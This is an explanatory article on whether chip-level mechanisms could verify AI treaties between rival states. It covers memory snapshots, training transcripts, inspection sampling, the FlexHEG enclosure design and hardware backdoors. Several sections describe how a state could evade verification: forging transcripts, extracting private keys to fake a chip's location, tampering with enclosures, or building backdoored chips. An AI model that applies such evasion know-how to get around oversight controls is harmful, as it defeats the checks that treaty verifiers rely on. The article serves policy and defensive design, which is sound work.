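# Whether on-chip mechanisms could verify international AI agreements between adversarial states

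## How could AI chips show that a state is keeping an agreement?

On-chip verification is a proposed way to check whether a state is keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The chips that train and run AI models would record, report or restrict what they compute, and another state or an international body would use the results to judge compliance. The proposal borrows from nuclear arms control. Engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology it would need.

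Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. These chips are expensive and mostly sit in large data centers, so a government may be able to count them, which it cannot do with algorithms or ideas.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. Both may prefer that both comply, but each would gain by secretly training a larger model while the other held back, and each knows this about the other. Watching from outside does not settle whether a state is complying, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one can use the same chips in the same building and differ only in their code and data.

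In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how a state or international body (the Verifier) could check the AI activity of a state or company (the Prover). The paper assumes that the Prover is willing to cheat only if it can still appear compliant, so the Verifier treats open refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the Verifier's task in two. The Verifier has to confirm that the Prover has accurately reported its declared uses of AI chips, meaning that a model came from the stated data and code and has the properties the agreement requires. It also has to confirm that there is no large undeclared use, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. Neither check is much use alone, since a state could document one training run perfectly while carrying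 out a forbidden one elsewhere.

### Signed firmware, attestation and hashes

Shavit's design uses standard computer security tools to control a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs its basic functions. A chip can have hardware that loads firmware only if it carries an approved cryptographic signature. The chipmaker creates the signature with a secret private key, and the chip checks it with a matching public key, which cannot produce new signatures. If the chipmaker signs only firmware that logs the chip's activity, the owner cannot simply install a version without logging. The chip must also prevent the owner from reinstalling an older signed version, which is called rollback. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

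Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software a chip is running. The chip uses its own private key to sign a statement of its identity and current software. Without attestation, an owner could get around the logging scheme by running old firmware for months and updating it the day before an inspector arrives.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same string. A Prover can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file as a commitment. The Verifier learns practically nothing about the contents, but the Prover cannot swap in a different file later.

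### From a memory snapshot to a training run

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and place one on each chip. In Shavit's scheme, the firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, freezes it briefly, copies the shard to storage that the Prover controls, and computes a hash of the shard. The firmware then either writes the hash into on-chip memory that only the firmware can alter, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts. If the hash goes to the server, the chip cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. On-chip storage suits data centers with no outside connection.

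The snapshots have to happen at random times because a Prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. They also have to be infrequent because the chips in a training run work in sync, and pausing one may delay the rest.

The shard is a fingerprint of the training run that produced it. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a million weights allow 2 to the power of a million combinations, so no two runs will arrive at the same shard by chance. The firmware must first find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests either logging the compiled code along with the memory, so that inspectors can later work out where the weights were, or having a trusted server approve the code before it runs.

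The Prover keeps a training transcript for each run so that fingerprints can be matched to it. The transcript contains the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. For each logged snapshot, the Prover reports hashes of the matching transcript. Small runs need transcripts too, because a shard without one could have come from a run of any size.

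The two sides then check the transcript without exposing it. They use a trusted cluster, a small set of computers with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which a neutral party runs or both sides oversee. The Verifier chooses some segments of the training run and supplies the hashes it has received. The Prover loads the real data, settings and checkpoints, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes. It then repeats the training steps from one checkpoint to the next and compares the result with what the Prover recorded, including the snapshot from the chip. The cluster reports only a pass or a fail to the Verifier.

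Once a transcript has passed, the cluster can check whether the run followed the agreement. It can count the operations used, search a random sample of the data for forbidden material, or put the finished model through agreed tests, such as tests of its skill at cyberattacks. The design can support rules about what a model can do as well as its size. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, but Shavit judged them far too inefficient for training models with billions of weights.

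These methods cover only chips that the Verifier knows about, so an international consortium would track every chip from the factory to its buyer and record its owner in a directory, updating the entry when someone resells or scraps the chip. A state that could make chips secretly or corrupt their manufacture would undermine this step. The Verifier then picks chips at random from the directory. Either an inspector visits the data center, or the Prover removes any sensitive storage and ships the chips to a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit includes this physical inspection because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signed firmware and attestation, though probably not without leaving damage.

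### Proving that a transcript is authentic

The design's hardest technical problem is checking the transcript. Re-running all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, and the results still would not match exactly, because small hardware-level differences make repeated runs diverge. The Verifier therefore has to re-run selected segments and accept approximate matches, a tolerance that leaves some room for cheating.

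Computer scientists had already studied the related problem of how a developer can show that it trained a model and did not steal it. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints during training and a checker re-runs a few of the intervals between them. The checker accepts the claim if each recomputed checkpoint falls within a small distance of the recorded one. Other researchers soon published ways to produce false records that pass this check.

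A treaty's Verifier needs a stricter proof than proof-of-learning, and Shavit calls it proof-of-training-transcript. A thief trying to fool proof-of-learning has the finished weights and perhaps the data but not the history of the training run, whereas a cheating Prover has the complete true history and can edit it. A thief also gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training a model honestly, but a state might willingly pay double to hide a forbidden run. Shavit defines success by how long the Verifier's check takes and the least time anyone would need to construct a substantially different transcript that still passes. A good protocol would make the check quick and the forgery prohibitively slow. The 2023 paper does not prove that any of its protocols does this.

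Shavit offers partial defenses instead. A Prover could disguise a long run as several short ones by claiming that each started from scratch, when it really started from the weights where the last one ended. Requiring every run to start from random weights generated in a known way from a short seed would expose this. The Prover could also commit to its data and settings by having the chip log their hash before training starts. Because no snapshots would exist yet, it could not tailor a false transcript to them. This second defense fails when the data does not exist before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. That gap was modest in 2023, but reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training leading models.

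The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover then has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. This may well deter a cautious government, but it does not let the Verifier estimate how likely a well-funded forgery is to succeed. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code built to fool partial re-running as an open problem.

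### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

If the transcript check works, a single incriminating snapshot is enough, and the Verifier can inspect a sample of chips instead of all of them. Shavit gives the required number as

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- p is the desired probability of catching the run
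- H is the size of the run, in arithmetic operations
- a is the number of operations one chip performs in a day
- T is the length of the run, in days
- C is the number of chips in the stock
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period, in days.

The run occupies at least H ÷ aT chips, so H ÷ aTC is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term with e is the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that one inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert it into the number of inspections needed to reach p. The last factor accounts for a long run passing through several rounds of inspection.

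A snapshot from before the run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore applies to runs of at least twice H, and a Verifier who wants to catch violations at the limit has to set H at half the limit. Shavit calculates that a Prover who tries to hide a run by using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and proves that using more chips for a shorter time can only raise that chance.

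In Shavit's main example, the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip released in 2022. The forbidden training run takes about 10²⁵ operations, a projection for a model with 280 billion weights. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. If the run lasts 30 days, it needs about 1,270 chips, or one in every 7,900, and roughly 95% of those will have logged a snapshot. The Verifier then has to inspect about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

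The staffing estimate does not include the trusted cluster. At one snapshot every ten days, 19,000 chips produce about 57,000 snapshots a month, and each needs a matching transcript. Many snapshots will come from the same runs, but checking them could easily cost more than the inspectors.

For runs that use a small share of the world's chips, the length of the run almost cancels out of the formula. With Shavit's settings, the number of inspections per year is then about 884 times the stock's total daily capacity divided by the size of the run, which makes the example easy to update. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, already double Shavit's figure. Most of those chips were slower than the ones in the example, though. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*,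 another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, compared with 30 million for Shavit's imagined stock.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its records whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The table applies the formula to these figures.

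| Stock, in H100-equivalents | Size of run, in operations | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's example) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 232,000 | 232 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 154,000 | 154 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 10²⁶ | 15,000 | 15 |
| 52 million (projected, end of 2026) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 401,000 | 401 |
| 52 million (projected, end of 2026) | 10²⁶ | 40,000 | 40 |

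These numbers are rough. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Shavit used 16-bit, although the ratios between chips are usually similar. Even so, 40 or fewer inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and larger runs would need fewer. A fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would take more inspectors to enforce every year as the stock of chips grows. It would also no longer single out the most advanced models, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

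In an agreement between two states, the one with fewer chips needs fewer inspections. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. That would have been around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Catching a run of 10²⁶ operations there would take about 1,500 inspections a year, so the logistics of sampling are not the main obstacle. That figure is correct only if every chip is in the directory, its log is accurate and forged transcripts are detected, and an adversary would attack those assumptions first.

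### What the design leaves out

Shavit concedes that chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features and some in places that governments could not trace. Because of these chips, the system can reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. The chips matter less as they age, but the decline is slow. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Each year of sales without logging firmware therefore adds chips that will matter for several more years, unless their makers can update them.

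Small training runs also escape verification, including those that adapt an existing model to a new purpose. Developers can do these runs on consumer graphics chips, and Shavit argues that policing people's personal computers would be unacceptable even if it were possible. Large runs are much harder on consumer chips because the chips exchange data slowly, at 64 gigabytes per second for a high-end gaming chip compared with 900 for an H100. Researchers have shown ways around this bottleneck, but they make training substantially slower and more expensive.

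A more difficult problem is that laboratories also use AI chips for climate models and similar work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from AI training. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored. That might be enough to start with between friendly governments, but an adversary that wanted to carry out a forbidden training run would probably use the exempt chips.

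The system also cannot control a model once it has been trained. The model's owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on ordinary hardware, so a Verifier who discovers a violation 30 days after the run ended is too late to prevent the model's spread. Shavit proposes inspecting continuously and setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the legal limit, which can catch a run before it finishes, although halving the threshold doubles the number of inspections.

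The design assumes that the most dangerous models take the most computation to train. Shavit noted intense disagreement about this in 2023, and pointed out that a much smaller model can often match a large one at a single narrow task. Evidence since then has weakened the link further. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that competing companies had better algorithms, which they found by spending much of their computing power on experiments. A limit on the size of single runs would not restrict those experiments. Size still matters, but a Verifier who cares about a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering H as algorithms improve, and a tenfold cut means ten times as many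 inspections.

Baker and colleagues instead cover any use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, including both the training and the mass deployment of models. A treaty with this scope could allow a state to train a powerful model but forbid it to deploy the model widely before certain safety tests. Snapshots could help here too, since a chip running a finished model also holds the model's weights in memory. Shavit considered this use of snapshots one of the easier extensions of the scheme. The Verifier would then check which model a chip was running and whether that model had passed its tests, however much computation had gone into training it.

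## Would the guarantees hold in a state's own data centers?

Every use of memory snapshots depends on firmware and secret keys inside chips that the Prover owns, houses and guards. If the Prover is a state, it can take the chips apart in its own laboratories for as long as it likes, and can defeat signed firmware and attestation even if the chips left the factory exactly as designed. Shavit's scheme therefore relies on inspectors finding the physical damage that most attacks leave, which tamper-evident packaging around each chip would make easier to spot. To hide a large training run, the Prover would have to tamper with nearly every chip in it, while inspectors who sample at random need to find only one altered chip.

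Chip security usually protects a device owner's secrets from outsiders, but under a treaty the owner is the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification of attackers based on how much they will spend and whether they fear discovery. Some spend little and fear being caught. Covert attackers spend heavily but still want to hide their actions, as a state would if it cheated on a treaty it claimed to honor. Open attackers spend heavily and do not care who finds out, as a state might once it had abandoned the treaty.

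### How capable an attacker?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following a bilateral agreement. Both were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, but they state that the views are their own. They tell readers to imagine the most capable state attackers, with physical access to the chips. Such a state might spend billions of dollars on AI projects and possibly billions more on evading verification.

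Safeguards should therefore make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take at least 25 years. Scher and Thiergart think weaker safeguards could still be useful, especially in combination. They also warn against assuming that states will behave like companies. AI companies avoid inefficient methods because they waste money, but a state that wanted to disguise its training could easily accept a 20% slowdown.

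### Proving where a chip is

Much depends on a chip's private key. Location attestation, for example, would use it to let a Verifier check remotely that declared chips have not moved to a secret data center. Servers at known locations send the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and each server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the signing device less than 150 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

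O'Gara and colleagues point out that a Prover gains little by delaying replies, because the Verifier can assume the worst about any chip it cannot locate. Unexpectedly fast replies are a bigger problem. If the Verifier estimates distance from typical internet delays, the Prover could make a chip seem closer than it is by renting a private fiber line. Using many servers and repeating the measurements would make this harder to sustain.

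None of these precautions help if the Prover can read the private key out of the chip. The Prover could then copy the key to another device at the declared address and move the chip somewhere else. The device's replies would carry valid signatures and arrive at the right speed, so the Verifier would wrongly conclude that the chip was still there. The Prover could also use the key to sign false statements about the chip's firmware or snapshots, so the weakness affects remote attestation in general.

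Nvidia's H100 already contains a key of this kind, though Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. They judge existing chips "likely insecure" against the attackers they have in mind because the chips do not appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing, not because anyone has demonstrated a theft of the H100's key. They acknowledge that it is difficult to be confident. Still, it is reasonable to treat an untested chip as insecure if a state may spend billions on attacking it. The remedy would be either new AI chips with better security or a secure device installed beside each existing chip.

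### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for a device beside the chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a substitute for a neutral inspector, whom rival states would struggle to agree on. The device is meant to be "robust to tampering even from state-level adversaries." A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes how engineers might build it.

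The design centers on the guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules. It can sign a certificate that a model stayed below a limit without revealing anything else about the model. The processor can be much slower than an AI chip, so its designers can keep it simple and publish the full design without exposing a chipmaker's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which takes roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

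In the stronger versions, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock, which the guarantee processor can read. The Verifier then does not have to rely on the AI chip's record of what it sent and received. The interlock can also encrypt the traffic between chips. Because the guarantee processor controls the encryption keys, it can determine which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on the fast links between H100s would take computation equal to about 3% of each chip's capacity. For existing servers, the most promising way to add an interlock is to replace or reprogram the network card.

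A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone has interfered with it. A tamper-responding enclosure also has sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through it, and a battery to keep them running when the power is off. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the private keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. The designers can also have it destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

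The guarantees are called "flexible" because the parties can change the rules after installation. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of the agreed parties have signed it. It can also block the AI chip if the owner does not install a required update within a set period, such as three months.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of counting the operations used to train a model on many chips. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip B would report 3,000 operations, and if chip A added these to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the true total of 3,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data, and sends the whole list with any data it passes on. For a million chips, the list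 is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes of data the chips exchange.

A Prover could try to evade the count by saving a partly trained model and later feeding it back in as new data. To prevent this, the interlock could require an auditor to vouch for any large amount of outside data, or require proof that the data had existed for several months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a Prover who kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

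### What the prototypes have shown

Petrie and Aarne know of no enclosure from public sources that yet provides the state-level security the design calls for. They concede that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate what defeating each additional device would cost an attacker. Four commercial devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, hold the highest rating under FIPS 140, a standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but researchers have broken an older IBM model.

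Those devices are also much easier to enclose than an AI chip. A Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure must release it without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. An enclosure would also complicate repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians cannot open an enclosure without destroying its contents, operators will have to include spare chips or throw away working hardware along with the broken part.

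The one FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. It shows that an added device can collect useful data, but it does not test whether an enclosure can keep a state out. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The rating is based on published work, and on the more cautious assessment where sources disagree, so a company or government could be further along in private. The table compares estimates of how long the hardware would take to develop.

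| Source | Hardware | Development | Time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | New AI chips with better security | At least 2 years | More than 1 further year |
| Scher and Thiergart | Secure device beside existing chips | 1 to 2 years | About 1 further year |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new AI chips | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 further years |
| Ansari, citing earlier work | On-chip metering | 18 months to 4 years | 4 further years |

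A device beside the chip can be put in place sooner because it can be much slower and simpler than an AI chip, and because technicians can add it to chips already in use. But the technicians would need temporary access to those chips, and the Verifier would have to know where the chips were. By Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimate, a serious effort begun that month would have put the devices in place between late 2026 and late 2027. Ansari's review suggests that most of the work remained to be done in April 2026.

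How secure the enclosure has to be depends on the standard. Petrie and Aarne ask only that cheating not be worthwhile for most states in most circumstances, a lower standard than making it 100 times harder. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect treaty that still made cheating less worthwhile, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for years after signing it.

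### The security record of AI chips

Baker and colleagues give reasons to doubt the security features built into the chips. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia have all had failures in the mechanism meant to restrict a device to signed firmware.

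The record is similar for confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to run agreed code on secret data without exposing the data to the machine's owner. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Researchers published further physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

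Some products have become harder to break. People could once remove Apple's software restrictions from many iPhones, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone without updates for several years. iPhones are a useful comparison because the attacker often owns the phone, as a state would own the chips in its data centers. They are weaker evidence of how well chips would resist a state, which could pay for methods that never become public.

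AI chips have had little outside testing. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chipmakers rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel said it found all 21 of its hardware vulnerabilities in 2024 internally, and Nvidia said it had no program to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programs rarely pay more than $100,000 for even the most serious hardware flaw, while Scher and Thiergart imagine a state spending billions.

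Commercial pressure also works against security, because protective measures can slow a chip and fixing a flaw can delay its release. Many of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended giving security functions a dedicated part of the chip, which is simpler to protect. Nvidia instead uses a processor that also handles other tasks.

Once a chip has left the factory, its maker can correct some firmware but cannot change the circuits or any code stored in read-only memory. The only full repair for a flaw in either is a new chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-center chips in 2023 alone, so replacing every chip now in use would cost much more.

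These objections apply most strongly to features inside the AI chip. Built-in features offer the clearest view of what a chip computes, according to Baker and colleagues, but the same chip then has to be both fast and secure. The designers of a separate device can put security first and fix a flaw in it without replacing the AI chip. FlexHEG has both advantages, and outsiders could test its published design. But the guarantee processor would still sit in the Prover's building, so its security depends on the enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne expect a state could defeat today.

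### With inspectors and without them

If the Prover admits inspectors, the enclosure does not have to keep a state out. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence over absolute tamper-proofing, and compares it to the IAEA's standard for nuclear material. Attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but opening and resealing thousands of enclosures under continuous video surveillance would be far harder than doing it once in a laboratory.

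The chance of catching a forbidden run depends on how reliably inspectors recognize tampering. In Shavit's main example, they have a 90% chance of finding a chip that recorded the run. Suppose the Prover has disabled the recording on every chip involved, so that only signs of tampering remain. The same number of inspections then gives about a 70% chance of catching the run if inspectors spot those signs half the time, and about 22% if they spot them one time in ten. More inspections would make up the difference only if the misses were independent. A state that found a way to tamper without leaving a visible trace would use it on every chip, so inspecting more chips in the same way would not help. Combining seals and cameras with other protections means the Prover has to defeat several protections without being noticed.

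Without inspectors, the Verifier cannot find out that a seal inside a closed building has been broken. It still receives signed messages, but a Prover who has extracted the keys can forge them. A tamper-responding enclosure could help. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, which would stop once the enclosure had erased its keys. The Verifier would then know something had happened, though it might need access to tell an attack from an ordinary fault. The signal is trustworthy only if the enclosure always erases the keys before an attacker can copy them. A purely remote system therefore needs an enclosure that can withstand attacks by a state, while a system with inspections does not.

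Tamper evidence also cannot restrain a state that openly leaves the agreement, expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. Only a mechanism that disables the chips would still limit their use. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a state could assign thousands of experts to defeating the mechanism and then use a successful method on all its chips. If the chips needed a new license every three months, they would stop working as their licenses ran out, and the state would have to break into thousands or even millions of enclosures to use them again.

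## Would they hold if the state makes its own chips?

A state that designs and manufactures its own AI chips can evade monitoring without breaking into the chips. It can build a hardware backdoor into the monitoring functions that lets it disable them at will, or it can make chips without monitoring functions and not declare them to the Verifier. These threats need different remedies, because inspecting declared chips more closely might expose a backdoor but would not help the Verifier find undeclared ones.

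Both threats matter for any agreement that includes China. The head of the Chinese company Huawei says its Ascend AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). That is the company's own claim, but it fits with *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), which describes Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon as set to dominate China's AI server market. If the United States were the Verifier, it would increasingly be checking chips that no American company designed.

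### Finding a hardware backdoor

Shavit notes that the chipmaker writes the firmware, so a chipmaker colluding with the Prover could sign a version that secretly disables logging. Someone could also alter the hardware during design or manufacture so that it produces false logs without detection. Shavit considers fully preventing such attacks a major global problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

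Remote attestation does not help here, because the chip's own firmware and circuits produce the signed statement. Malicious firmware can report the hash of the approved version, and a dishonest designer might keep copies of the chips' private keys. Security researchers often assume that the manufacturer is dishonest but the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues have to consider a government that directs the designer, the manufacturer, the data center operator and the user. They found that the specific problems this raises had received little or no research as of early 2025.

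Shavit's main suggestion is to use open-source designs for the root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. Google's OpenTitan project has produced one such design, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, all American companies, have agreed to build another, called Caliptra, into their chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, with other circuits performing its functions. To rule this out, the Verifier would have to see how the root of trust connects to the rest of the chip, which chipmakers usually keep secret.

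The two sides could instead review the whole design together. Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict rules against leaks. Existing methods would be enough to organize this, but Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that governments would accept it. Companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and their home governments would treat exposure as an economic and perhaps military risk. Baker and colleagues reply that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs.

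Even a full review can miss a well-hidden flaw. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though outside experts could read both. Aarne and Petrie think flaws would be harder to insert unnoticed if designers had to justify every choice to the other side as they made it.

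### Comparing finished chips with the design

A design review does not show that the factory followed the design. To check that, inspectors could pick finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Chip companies already do this to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have 100 layers with features a few nanometers across, but Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could work faster by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer.

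Inspectors still lack a reliable way to check that the photographed circuits match the designers' code for the chip. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Inspectors could try to regenerate the layout from the code, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

Harack and colleagues also object that stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors never examine the chips that the Prover uses. Nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical, so inspectors could test dozens of clean chips while others contained a backdoor.

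How much this matters depends on how many altered chips the Prover needs. By Shavit's figures, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, even if every chip ran at full speed. If all 13,000 were altered and inspectors examined one finished chip in every 1,000, their chance of missing every altered chip would be about two in a million. But stealing a model might take only one altered chip, which inspectors would almost certainly miss. Harack and colleagues accept that random inspection is more useful when cheating requires many altered chips.

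Random comparison could therefore be a powerful way to detect chips altered in the factory, once someone has solved the matching problem. It cannot detect a backdoor in the agreed design, because every chip would match that design.

### More inspections do not make up for a hidden backdoor

Shavit's sampling formula assumes that an inspector who picks a chip with evidence of a forbidden run will recognize the evidence. A backdoor could make that unlikely. The following extension, which is not in Shavit's paper, adds q, the probability that inspecting an implicated chip reveals the violation:

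s ≥ [ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q × (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

The other symbols mean the same as before. In Shavit's main example, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run is about 1 in 8,000. For numbers that small, log(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so the number of inspections grows in proportion to 1/q.

| q | Inspections per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
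|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shavit's assumption) | 232,000 | 232 |
| 0.5 | 464,000 | 464 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 2,320 |
| 0.01 | 23 million | 23,200 |
| 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The example has 10 million chips, so at q = 0.01 inspectors would have to examine each chip more than twice a year. At q = 0 the denominator is log 1, which is zero, so the formula has no solution.

The table is optimistic for values between 0 and 1 because inspectors' misses would not be independent, just as they would not be with physical tampering. If every chip had the same backdoor and the inspection method had a 10% chance of working at all, the Verifier would have at most a 10% chance of catching the run, however many chips it inspected.

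### Making the verification processor separately

Another approach is to move the security functions from the AI chip to a separate chip that is simple enough to check. Harack and colleagues say that inspectors can reliably photograph single-layer chips made with much older manufacturing processes. Such chips are slow, but that matters less for a device that only monitors, such as FlexHEG's guarantee processor. However, a chip simple enough to photograph may be too slow to recheck part of an AI chip's work.

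Each side would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with this processor. The Prover has as much reason to worry as the Verifier, since a monitoring device could also spy on its owner or shut the chips down. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Researchers have also proposed location tracking and remote shutdown for verifying treaties, so China would be unlikely to accept an American device that performed these functions.

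Aarne and Petrie offer several ways around this distrust. The two sides could design the processor together from scratch. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not work without a matching one in the other. The mechanism that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one made by each side. Aarne and Petrie suggest this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

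Alternatively, each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to open. This would not work for the processors, because a side that built its rival's processors could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use it to disable the rival's chips.

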